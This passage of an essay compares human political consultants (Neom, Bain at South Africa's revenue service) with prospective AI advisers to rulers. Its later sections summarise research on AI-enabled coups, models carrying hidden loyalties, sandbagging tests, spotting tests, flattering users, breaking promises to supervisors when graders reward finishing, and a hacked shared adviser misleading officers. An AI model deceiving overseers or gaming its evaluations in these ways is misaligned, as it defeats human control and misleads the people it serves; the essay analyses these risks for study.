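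The students were not a nationally representative sample, and the reform was imaginary, so it had no consequences for them. Still, the results leave rulers with an awkward choice, because experts are most candid when they are new, which is when the public trusts them least.

### Vision 2030 and Neom

Saudi Arabia has tried this on a much larger scale. In December 2015 McKinsey's research arm published a study of how the kingdom could live without oil. The next month Mohammed bin Salman, soon to be crown prince, told The Economist that "McKinsey participates with us in many studies" (quoted in Jones). In April 2016 he launched Vision 2030, a plan for the kingdom to live without oil.

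The most famous project in Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan is Neom, a new region on the Red Sea that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced in 2017 with a planned cost of $500 billion. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal described 2,300 pages of planning documents by BCG, McKinsey and Oliver Wyman, which included proposals for flying taxis and a giant artificial moon. Neom's centrepiece later became The Line, a planned city for millions of people inside two parallel skyscrapers 170 kilometres long.

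Il Post's *La città futuristica saudita “The Line” non sarà poi così grandiosa* (2025) explains that planners had badly underestimated the cost of The Line and the time needed to build it. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that internal auditors had estimated the full design would cost $8.8 trillion and take until 2080. According to the newspaper, the auditors also found that executives, sometimes with McKinsey's help, had used unrealistically optimistic assumptions to justify rising costs. McKinsey denied manipulating any figures.

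The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which owns Neom, then asked consultants whether The Line was feasible, according to Dezeen's *Saudi Arabia seeks advice from consultants on The Line feasibility*. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia hits reset on NEOM* reports that Neom called such reviews "common practice".

Neom had once expected 1.5 million residents by 2030, then 300,000, but by May 2026 it expected at most 100,000, according to Martin (2026) in *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*. It had also put off The Line and Trojena, a mountain resort that was to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, until after 2030. It still planned to spend about $3 billion on an industrial city with a port, where it hoped AI companies would build data centres. The Line was still at a standstill in October, according to Hochwarth (2026) in *The Line wird immer kleiner*. Experts told Times Higher Education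 that a planned research university will probably never open (*Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans*, 2026).

Much of this fits Jones's account, including the new consultants who checked the work of the old ones. But the Saudi government eventually changed its mind. The finance minister said it would cancel projects "without blinking", and Martin attributes the retreat to budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about feasibility, even before a war with Iran hurt confidence. Jones had suggested that rulers with less money would be less prone to magical thinking, and the Saudi government seems to have become more realistic within one reign as money became tighter.

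Judging Vision 2030 by Neom alone would also be unfair. The share of Saudi women in the labour force roughly doubled and passed the plan's 30 per cent target years early. But the crown prince's decisions to relax restrictions on women probably mattered more than any consultant's strategy.

The consultants' work had little to do with how the Saudi crown prince secured power. In 2017 he replaced his cousin as heir and detained dozens of princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. He needed the king's support and loyal guards to do this. The expensive failure of The Line has not visibly threatened his position.

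A McKinsey document came closer to helping him keep power. The New York Times reported in 2018 that it measured the reaction on Twitter to Saudi austerity measures and named three people who were driving the criticism. The authorities later arrested one of them and imprisoned the brothers of another. McKinsey said the document was for internal use and that it was horrified that someone might have misused it. Nobody has shown that officials acted on the document, and they could have found the critics on Twitter without it.

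### Bain and the South African Revenue Service

In South Africa, consultants helped to dismantle the South African Revenue Service (SARS), an institution that worked, under President Jacob Zuma. Two judicial inquiries investigated. Judge Robert Nugent led the first, and Judge Raymond Zondo led the second, into "state capture", the takeover of public bodies for private gain.

SARS was one of the country's best institutions. The Nugent Commission's *Final Report* (2018) cites a 2014 International Monetary Fund review, which found that SARS met good international practice on 15 of 27 measures and was one step below it on 11 of the other 12.

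To win government contracts, Bain hired a company owned by two men in the entertainment business who could introduce it to politicians. A witness told the State Capture Commission (2022) that the company's fee of 3.6 million rand a year made it the second-highest paid of Bain's 53 outside advisers worldwide. Vittorio Massone, the head of Bain's South African office, met Zuma at least ten times. He also began meeting Tom Moyane, who wanted to run SARS.

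Before Moyane had the job, Bain had given him a plan. The Nugent Commission reconstructs the sequence from slides and emails:

- **October 2013:** Bain prepared 26 slides called "SARS 2.0", using only public information, which called for a transformation of the service.
- **April 2014:** After a meeting with Zuma, Massone wrote to a colleague that SARS was a "go, right after the elections".
- **June 2014:** Bain presented Moyane with a plan for his first 100 days. One slide recommended identifying people who might hamper change, including some "to neutralize". Later that month they discussed a new organisation chart.
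- **September 2014:** Zuma's government appointed Moyane.
- **December 2014:** SARS invited five firms to bid for a review of the service. Bain finished some of its bid documents, including the price, within a day.

Bain won the review for 2.38 million rand, after a 50 per cent discount. SARS, under Moyane, then gave Bain the restructuring work without competitive bidding, for another 164 million rand (roughly $12 million).

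The new structure displaced some 200 managers. It broke up the centre for large companies, which had brought in about 30 per cent of revenue, and sent its lawyers and auditors to separate divisions. Units that investigated organised crime and complex cases disappeared. An order to stop a suspect company from hiding its assets now needed eight to twelve signatures, up from four to six. Customs inspections took two days in 2013 and 23 days in 2018.

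Massone told the inquiry that the structure would have worked if people had used it as Bain intended. The Nugent Commission accepted that specialists could work well in such divisions, but only with proper consultation and a plan for the change. Bain had hardly asked SARS managers why the agency worked as it did.

Moyane did much of the damage himself. He stopped a programme to modernise the computer systems and created what Judge Nugent called a culture of fear. The chief operating officer, whom Bain's slides had proposed "testing", resigned within weeks of Moyane's arrival, before Bain had a contract. Massone wrote to a colleague that he was now "scared by Tom". Nugent thought the outcome was inevitable once Moyane arrived, in which case Bain's advice was not essential. But Bain probably made the takeover quicker and more thorough, because Moyane had come from running the prison service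 and would otherwise have had to find someone else to redesign a tax authority of 14,000 people.

Zuma's party nevertheless forced him to resign in February 2018, while Moyane still ran SARS. The new president, Cyril Ramaphosa, suspended Moyane the next month and dismissed him that November.

The plan began to come out when Solomon Tshitangano, a procurement official at the National Treasury, noticed that Bain had apparently prepared its bid in a day. A lawyer for the inquiry therefore asked Massone whether he had met Moyane beforehand, and Massone admitted to one meeting. The inquiry demanded a full list, and Bain eventually delivered 23 files of mostly irrelevant documents that also contained the revealing emails. Massone left for Italy, citing illness, and did not testify again.

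### What the clients were paying for

The Gulf rulers gained some useful knowledge from foreign experts, especially at the start. The experts also provided staff to do the work, since the rulers often set up new agencies for them instead of using their own ministries. Foreign experts brought less credibility than the rulers expected, at least among Kuwaiti students.

Moyane learned very little from Bain, which had hardly any experience of tax collection and copied what it considered best practice from other countries. But hiring Bain let him put a foreign firm's name to a decision he had already made. SARS's advisory board approved the new structure after a presentation of about an hour, although the board's chairman didn't know what structure it would replace. The State Capture Commission lists using consultants to justify changes as one of the methods of the takeover. RAND's work in Vietnam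 had also given officials reasons for what they already wanted to do, but Bain, unlike RAND, had helped its client choose his targets before he took office.

Bain's defence has changed. Its lawyers first gave the Nugent inquiry an innocent explanation for the slide about neutralising people. The inquiry found no evidence that Bain's Boston head office took part, but held that a parent firm cannot sell its reputation and then disown the work. In December Bain & Company (2018) called the project "a serious failure" for South Africa, SARS and itself. It repaid its fees with interest, almost 217 million rand, but Nugent wrote that repayment without the full truth was "marketing".

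Bain & Company still disputes part of the case, objecting in a later response that the Zondo report suggested its role was unlawful without specifically stating why. This may be a fair legal point about the contracts, but it doesn't explain the meetings or the slides. In 2022, South Africa's Treasury barred Bain from government work for ten years.

Individual consultants fared better. Marchant and Ntuli (2026) report in *Unaccountable 00048*, written for the campaign group Open Secrets, that several members of Bain's SARS team moved to BCG soon after the full story became public.

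## What would change if the adviser were an AI system

Consultants in the Gulf monarchies softened their advice because a ruler could end their contracts and cancel their visas. An AI adviser has no career to protect, and it can read a ministry's files overnight and talk to a thousand officials at once. It might therefore escape some of the limits on human advisers, but other limits, which come from the ruler, his officials and his enemies, would remain.

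### What exclusive access to advice would add

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that AI could help a few people take power. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and that a company could run in millions of copies.

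Much of their argument is about AI that does the work of soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and those people can refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without persuading anybody.

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" discusses strategic advice under what it calls exclusive access, where a few executives or senior officials might have much better AI than everyone else. They could use its advice to seize power without replacing any soldiers. A head of state could use it to win elections by large margins, find legal loopholes, and remove the checks on his power one at a time, with an innocent explanation for each step. Plotters in an ordinary coup could use it to convince officers that the coup had already succeeded.

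The advantage depends on other people not having the same help. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had these capabilities, and therefore recommends sharing strategic AI widely. Wide sharing would probably help, but equal access doesn't always produce equal benefits. In the simulation of campaign advertising, the side with more money gained more from testing even when both sides tested. A president with an army and a treasury might likewise gain more from an AI adviser than an opposition using the same one.

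An AI adviser could also help a leader get an obedient workforce. He could ask it how to get loyal AI systems deployed in the army, and whether they were loyal enough yet to support a coup.

### Loyalty without a throne to seize

In the vizier model, an able adviser is dangerous because he can tell when treason is safe. An AI adviser has no wage to compare with a bribe, and no court would accept it as king. A weak ruler who would never dare to hire an adviser as able as Richelieu might therefore use an equally able AI system. If so, AI would most help rulers who have had to settle for mediocre advisers.

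But someone who builds an AI adviser could train a hidden loyalty into it instead of bribing it, and every copy would have that loyalty. Forethought argues that once AI does most of the work of building AI, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Such a system could give good advice to the person it secretly served and bad advice to his opponents. It could also deliberately do badly in tests to hide its abilities from everyone else. In 2025, it would have been very hard to train such a loyalty into a well-known model unnoticed. Still, most rulers will get their adviser from an American or Chinese company, so they will have to worry about the supplier's loyalty instead of the minister's.

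Louis XIII could trust Richelieu partly because Richelieu would probably have fallen with him. A ruler can't rely on a shared fate with an AI adviser, because the company that sells the model can also sell it to the ruler's successor.

A ruler can test an AI system far more thoroughly than Kautilya could test a minister. He could offer thousands of invented plots to copies that remember none of the earlier ones. But a capable model may recognise a test, just as a minister might have recognised one of Kautilya's traps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, and then does what the user wants. The researchers picked their examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

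An AI system may also pursue goals that nobody gave it. In that case, according to Forethought, a leader might carry out a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared to obey him, and then lose power to them.

### Candour

Human advisers flatter out of fear or ambition, whereas AI systems learn to in training, because people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The users trusted the flattering answers more.

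Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a related habit, in which a model learns to give the answers its grader rewards. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave each model a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

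| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

OpenAI never released these versions, and coding differs from politics, so the figures don't measure how a chatbot would advise a president. But they suggest that more training of this kind can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will score well. A ruler who rates his adviser's answers, or has his staff adjust the model to suit him, acts as a grader. If the grader is instead an automated test at the company that built the model, the ruler may get plans that would score well on that test but are useless to him, even if they don't flatter him.

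An AI adviser has two advantages. Jones found that advisers in the Gulf were most candid when they were new, and a ruler can make an AI adviser new again by starting a fresh conversation. He can also ask for the case against his plan without embarrassing anyone. Ulf Kristersson said in August 2025, as Sweden's prime minister, that he used chatbots for a second opinion, including to ask whether he should think the complete opposite. But a ruler who dislikes the second opinion can keep asking, as the Saudi officials did when they asked how to cut energy use without raising prices and eventually got a consultant to look into it.

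Even a candid adviser needs honest information. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on what its author calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". When people fear punishment they hide their opinions, so the data used to train a regime's AI contains less of what the regime needs to know. The author found that AI censored Chinese text less accurately where censorship and repression had been heavier, and that the loss was larger during crises. The experiment used older systems, and a better model may infer more from less data. But it still can't read opinions that nobody has expressed, and a ruler most needs to know those opinions in a crisis.

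### One adviser for every official

Good advisers have always been scarce. Prussia needed decades of examinations and war games to produce a few dozen staff officers who reasoned alike, whereas a government could now give every official the same AI adviser in a week. This would help officials coordinate, since those in distant provinces would get advice consistent with the capital's plan.

A shared AI adviser would also give plotters a single target. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on one AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has practically succeeded. In the earlier example of two battalion commanders, each joined if he thought the other was more than 60 per cent likely to join. Plotters who controlled both commanders' adviser could raise both estimates above 60 per cent at once, without winning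 over either man. A government that still controlled the adviser could likewise use it to make the coup look hopeless.

A council protects a ruler against disloyal ministers because its members can expose one another's lies. A shared AI adviser would also weaken this protection. Two copies of one model would probably share any hidden loyalty and blind spots, so a ruler who consulted both would learn little more than from one. He would do better to consult models from different suppliers.

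### Plans and the people who carry them out

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but that "seeing is not enforcing". A police state still needs people to make arrests, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Yanukovych could see the crowd in Kyiv in 2014 and still lost the city.

If a plan to seize emergency powers needs ten officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing his part, all ten will do so about 35 per cent of the time. The table uses invented numbers, including these, to compare this plan with one that needs only five officials and one that uses machines that always obey. For each plan, it multiplies the chance that everyone needed does their part by the chance that the plan is sound.

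| Chance that the plan is sound | Ten officials | Five officials | Obedient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 35% | 60% |
| 90% | 31% | 53% | 90% |

With ten officials, a much better plan adds only about 10 points, while replacing the officials adds 39 even with the worse plan. A clever adviser can still do a lot by finding a plan that needs fewer people, which is more or less the subject of Luttwak's handbook. The example assumes that the officials decide independently, but in a real crisis they would watch one another, so they might all obey or all stay at home.

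Surveillance can help a ruler find unreliable officers and officials, but it also casts suspicion on loyal ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system that deals in probabilities must trade missed threats against false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a regime's 100,000 officers and officials are plotting. A system that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will also accuse about 5,000 loyal people, some of whom may then have a reason to plot. A stricter standard might accuse only 500 loyal people but miss half the plotters.

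*AI as Strategist*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), gives another reason why analysis isn't enough. It takes strategy to be the smallest set of choices that can guide everyone else's, and a choice guides other people only if they expect the organisation to stick to it. In his model, a strategist needs formal control most when people disagree about what is right and doubt the strategist's judgement. AI therefore needs the least authority where data is plentiful. Coups and successions are rare and unlike one another, so on this account officials would want to know that the ruler himself backed an AI's plan before they risked anything on it. But Gans is making assumptions about what AI will be good at, and officials may come to trust a system that is often right.

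AI workers could remove a ruler's problem of disobedient officials. *Law-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that government AI systems may be much more willing than human officials to follow unlawful orders unless developers design them to obey the law. It calls systems that follow such orders "AI henchmen". Their job differs from an adviser's, but a government could use the same model for both.

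### Will it refuse?

Human advisers have rarely refused to help a ruler gain or keep power, and a ruler whose consultant objected could usually hire another. No profession of advisers has ever gotten all its members to refuse such work, but a developer can train every copy of a model to do so.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested how well five leading models resist authoritarian requests. In March 2026 he gave them 138 scenarios, which included requests to build a system of mass surveillance and to target a company's critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from a plain request to an innocent-looking change in the code of an openly repressive system. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

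| Form of the request | How the models responded |
|---|---|
| Direct | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80% |
| Euphemistic | All complied a little more often |
| Spread over several messages | Claude and GPT still resisted everything. Grok resisted far less, and DeepSeek complied every time |
| Placed in a document | GPT resisted everything, Gemini did well, and Claude did somewhat worse than before |
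| A change to existing code | All five complied almost every time |

Many of these scenarios concern building tools rather than giving advice. The closest to strategic counsel is a request to design a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary", and Grok complied. Hall had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with human ones, and companies have since replaced these models. He also tested only the public versions, and a head of state or a company's chief executive might be able to get a version without the safeguards.

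A ruler needs only one capable model that will help him, so the differences between models' refusal rates matter more than the average. If Claude refuses, he can try DeepSeek, much as ministers in Bahrain could turn to another consulting firm. Refusal would slow him down more if the compliant models were much worse at strategy.

Some people argue that models shouldn't refuse, because the same request can describe ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model can't see, and because private companies shouldn't overrule an elected government. Hall takes this argument seriously, but he thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build.

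### Current ability and current use

Current models forecast very well but are less reliable at open-ended work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, down from 20 a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so having more advisers does not make up for having worse ones. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A month earlier, *We tried to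 automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) had reported an average score of 65 per cent for the leaders at that time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A ruler's strategist has to decide which questions to ask as well as answer them, so the job is more like Epoch's tasks than a forecasting tournament.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the federal cabinet in January 2026, analysing decisions as ministers made them and giving technical advice. By Jones's account, the ruler of Dubai had once cut a school adviser's timetable to three years and met no resistance. Whether the AI system would object to such a deadline depends partly on how the government sets up the system.

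Most other known uses are more modest. President Lee's office, for example, used Gemini to check legal facts. Trump's questions to Grok about Venezuela are still the closest thing to strategic advice on the public record. Russia's parliament plans to compare Russian and foreign models at analysing laws, preparing briefing papers and handling citizens' appeals, according to Москва 24's *В Госдуме проверят возможности ИИ для работы депутатов* (2026). Ведомости's *«Единая Россия» будет учить политиков работать с ИИ* (2026) reports that United Russia intends to train its politicians to work with AI.

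The Russian parties don't seem to expect AI to replace their political technologists. At a public relations forum in November 2026, the United Russia senator Sergei Perminov said the party needed results that voters could confirm every day, not quick techniques for election day. He also said that both his party and its rivals had noticed growing distrust of AI-made content, according to Коммерсантъ's *Партийцы обсудили на форуме «Дни PR-26» настоящее и будущее политтехнологий* (2026). Orbán's campaign had met the same distrust that spring. The parties in parliament no longer see consultants as technologists for a single campaign, according to Ведомости's *Чего ждут от политконсультантов в эпоху ИИ* (2026). *Профессия политконсультанта стала меняться* (Литвинов, 2026) describes a consultants' congress that discussed moving from elections to "social architecture" and work on people's values.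 Consultants have an obvious interest in work that never ends, but nobody will be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

### No human adviser was superhuman

Someone who expects a great deal from AI advisers can reasonably object that the record of human advisers is weak evidence about how AI would perform. People may be poor political strategists because they get too little feedback, not because there is nothing to learn. An AI strategist could study every recorded election and coup, while a human strategist works on perhaps sixty races in a career.

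Forecasting shows how quickly the comparison between AI and human advisers can change. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes a founder's claim that the founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Better forecasts would have been very useful to Olivares before he ordered the Portuguese nobles to join his army.

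The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* rejects the premise, calling it a scandal that the 1990s dream of superintelligence still shapes debate. This is a weak objection, because an idea's origin doesn't show that it is false, and AI has already overtaken people at much that once seemed safely human.

It is more convincing to grant that the adviser is superhuman and then ask what its client could do with the advice. Helfferich had the better argument about the submarines in January 1917, and the war games of 1964 gave Johnson's officials a good forecast of how the bombing would go. In both cases the people in charge ignored good advice. A superhuman adviser to an army captain who wanted to stage a coup would presumably tell him to wait until he was a general. The advice would be sound, but there are few generals' posts, and his rivals may be getting the same advice.

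This reply is incomplete, because AI already persuades people better than expert debaters do. A superhuman adviser might get a stubborn ruler to listen, which Helfferich failed to do, or show the captain how to win promotion over his rivals. But a ruler whose adviser can talk him into anything is like Machiavelli's unwise prince, who hands everything to one very capable man and governs well only for a short time.
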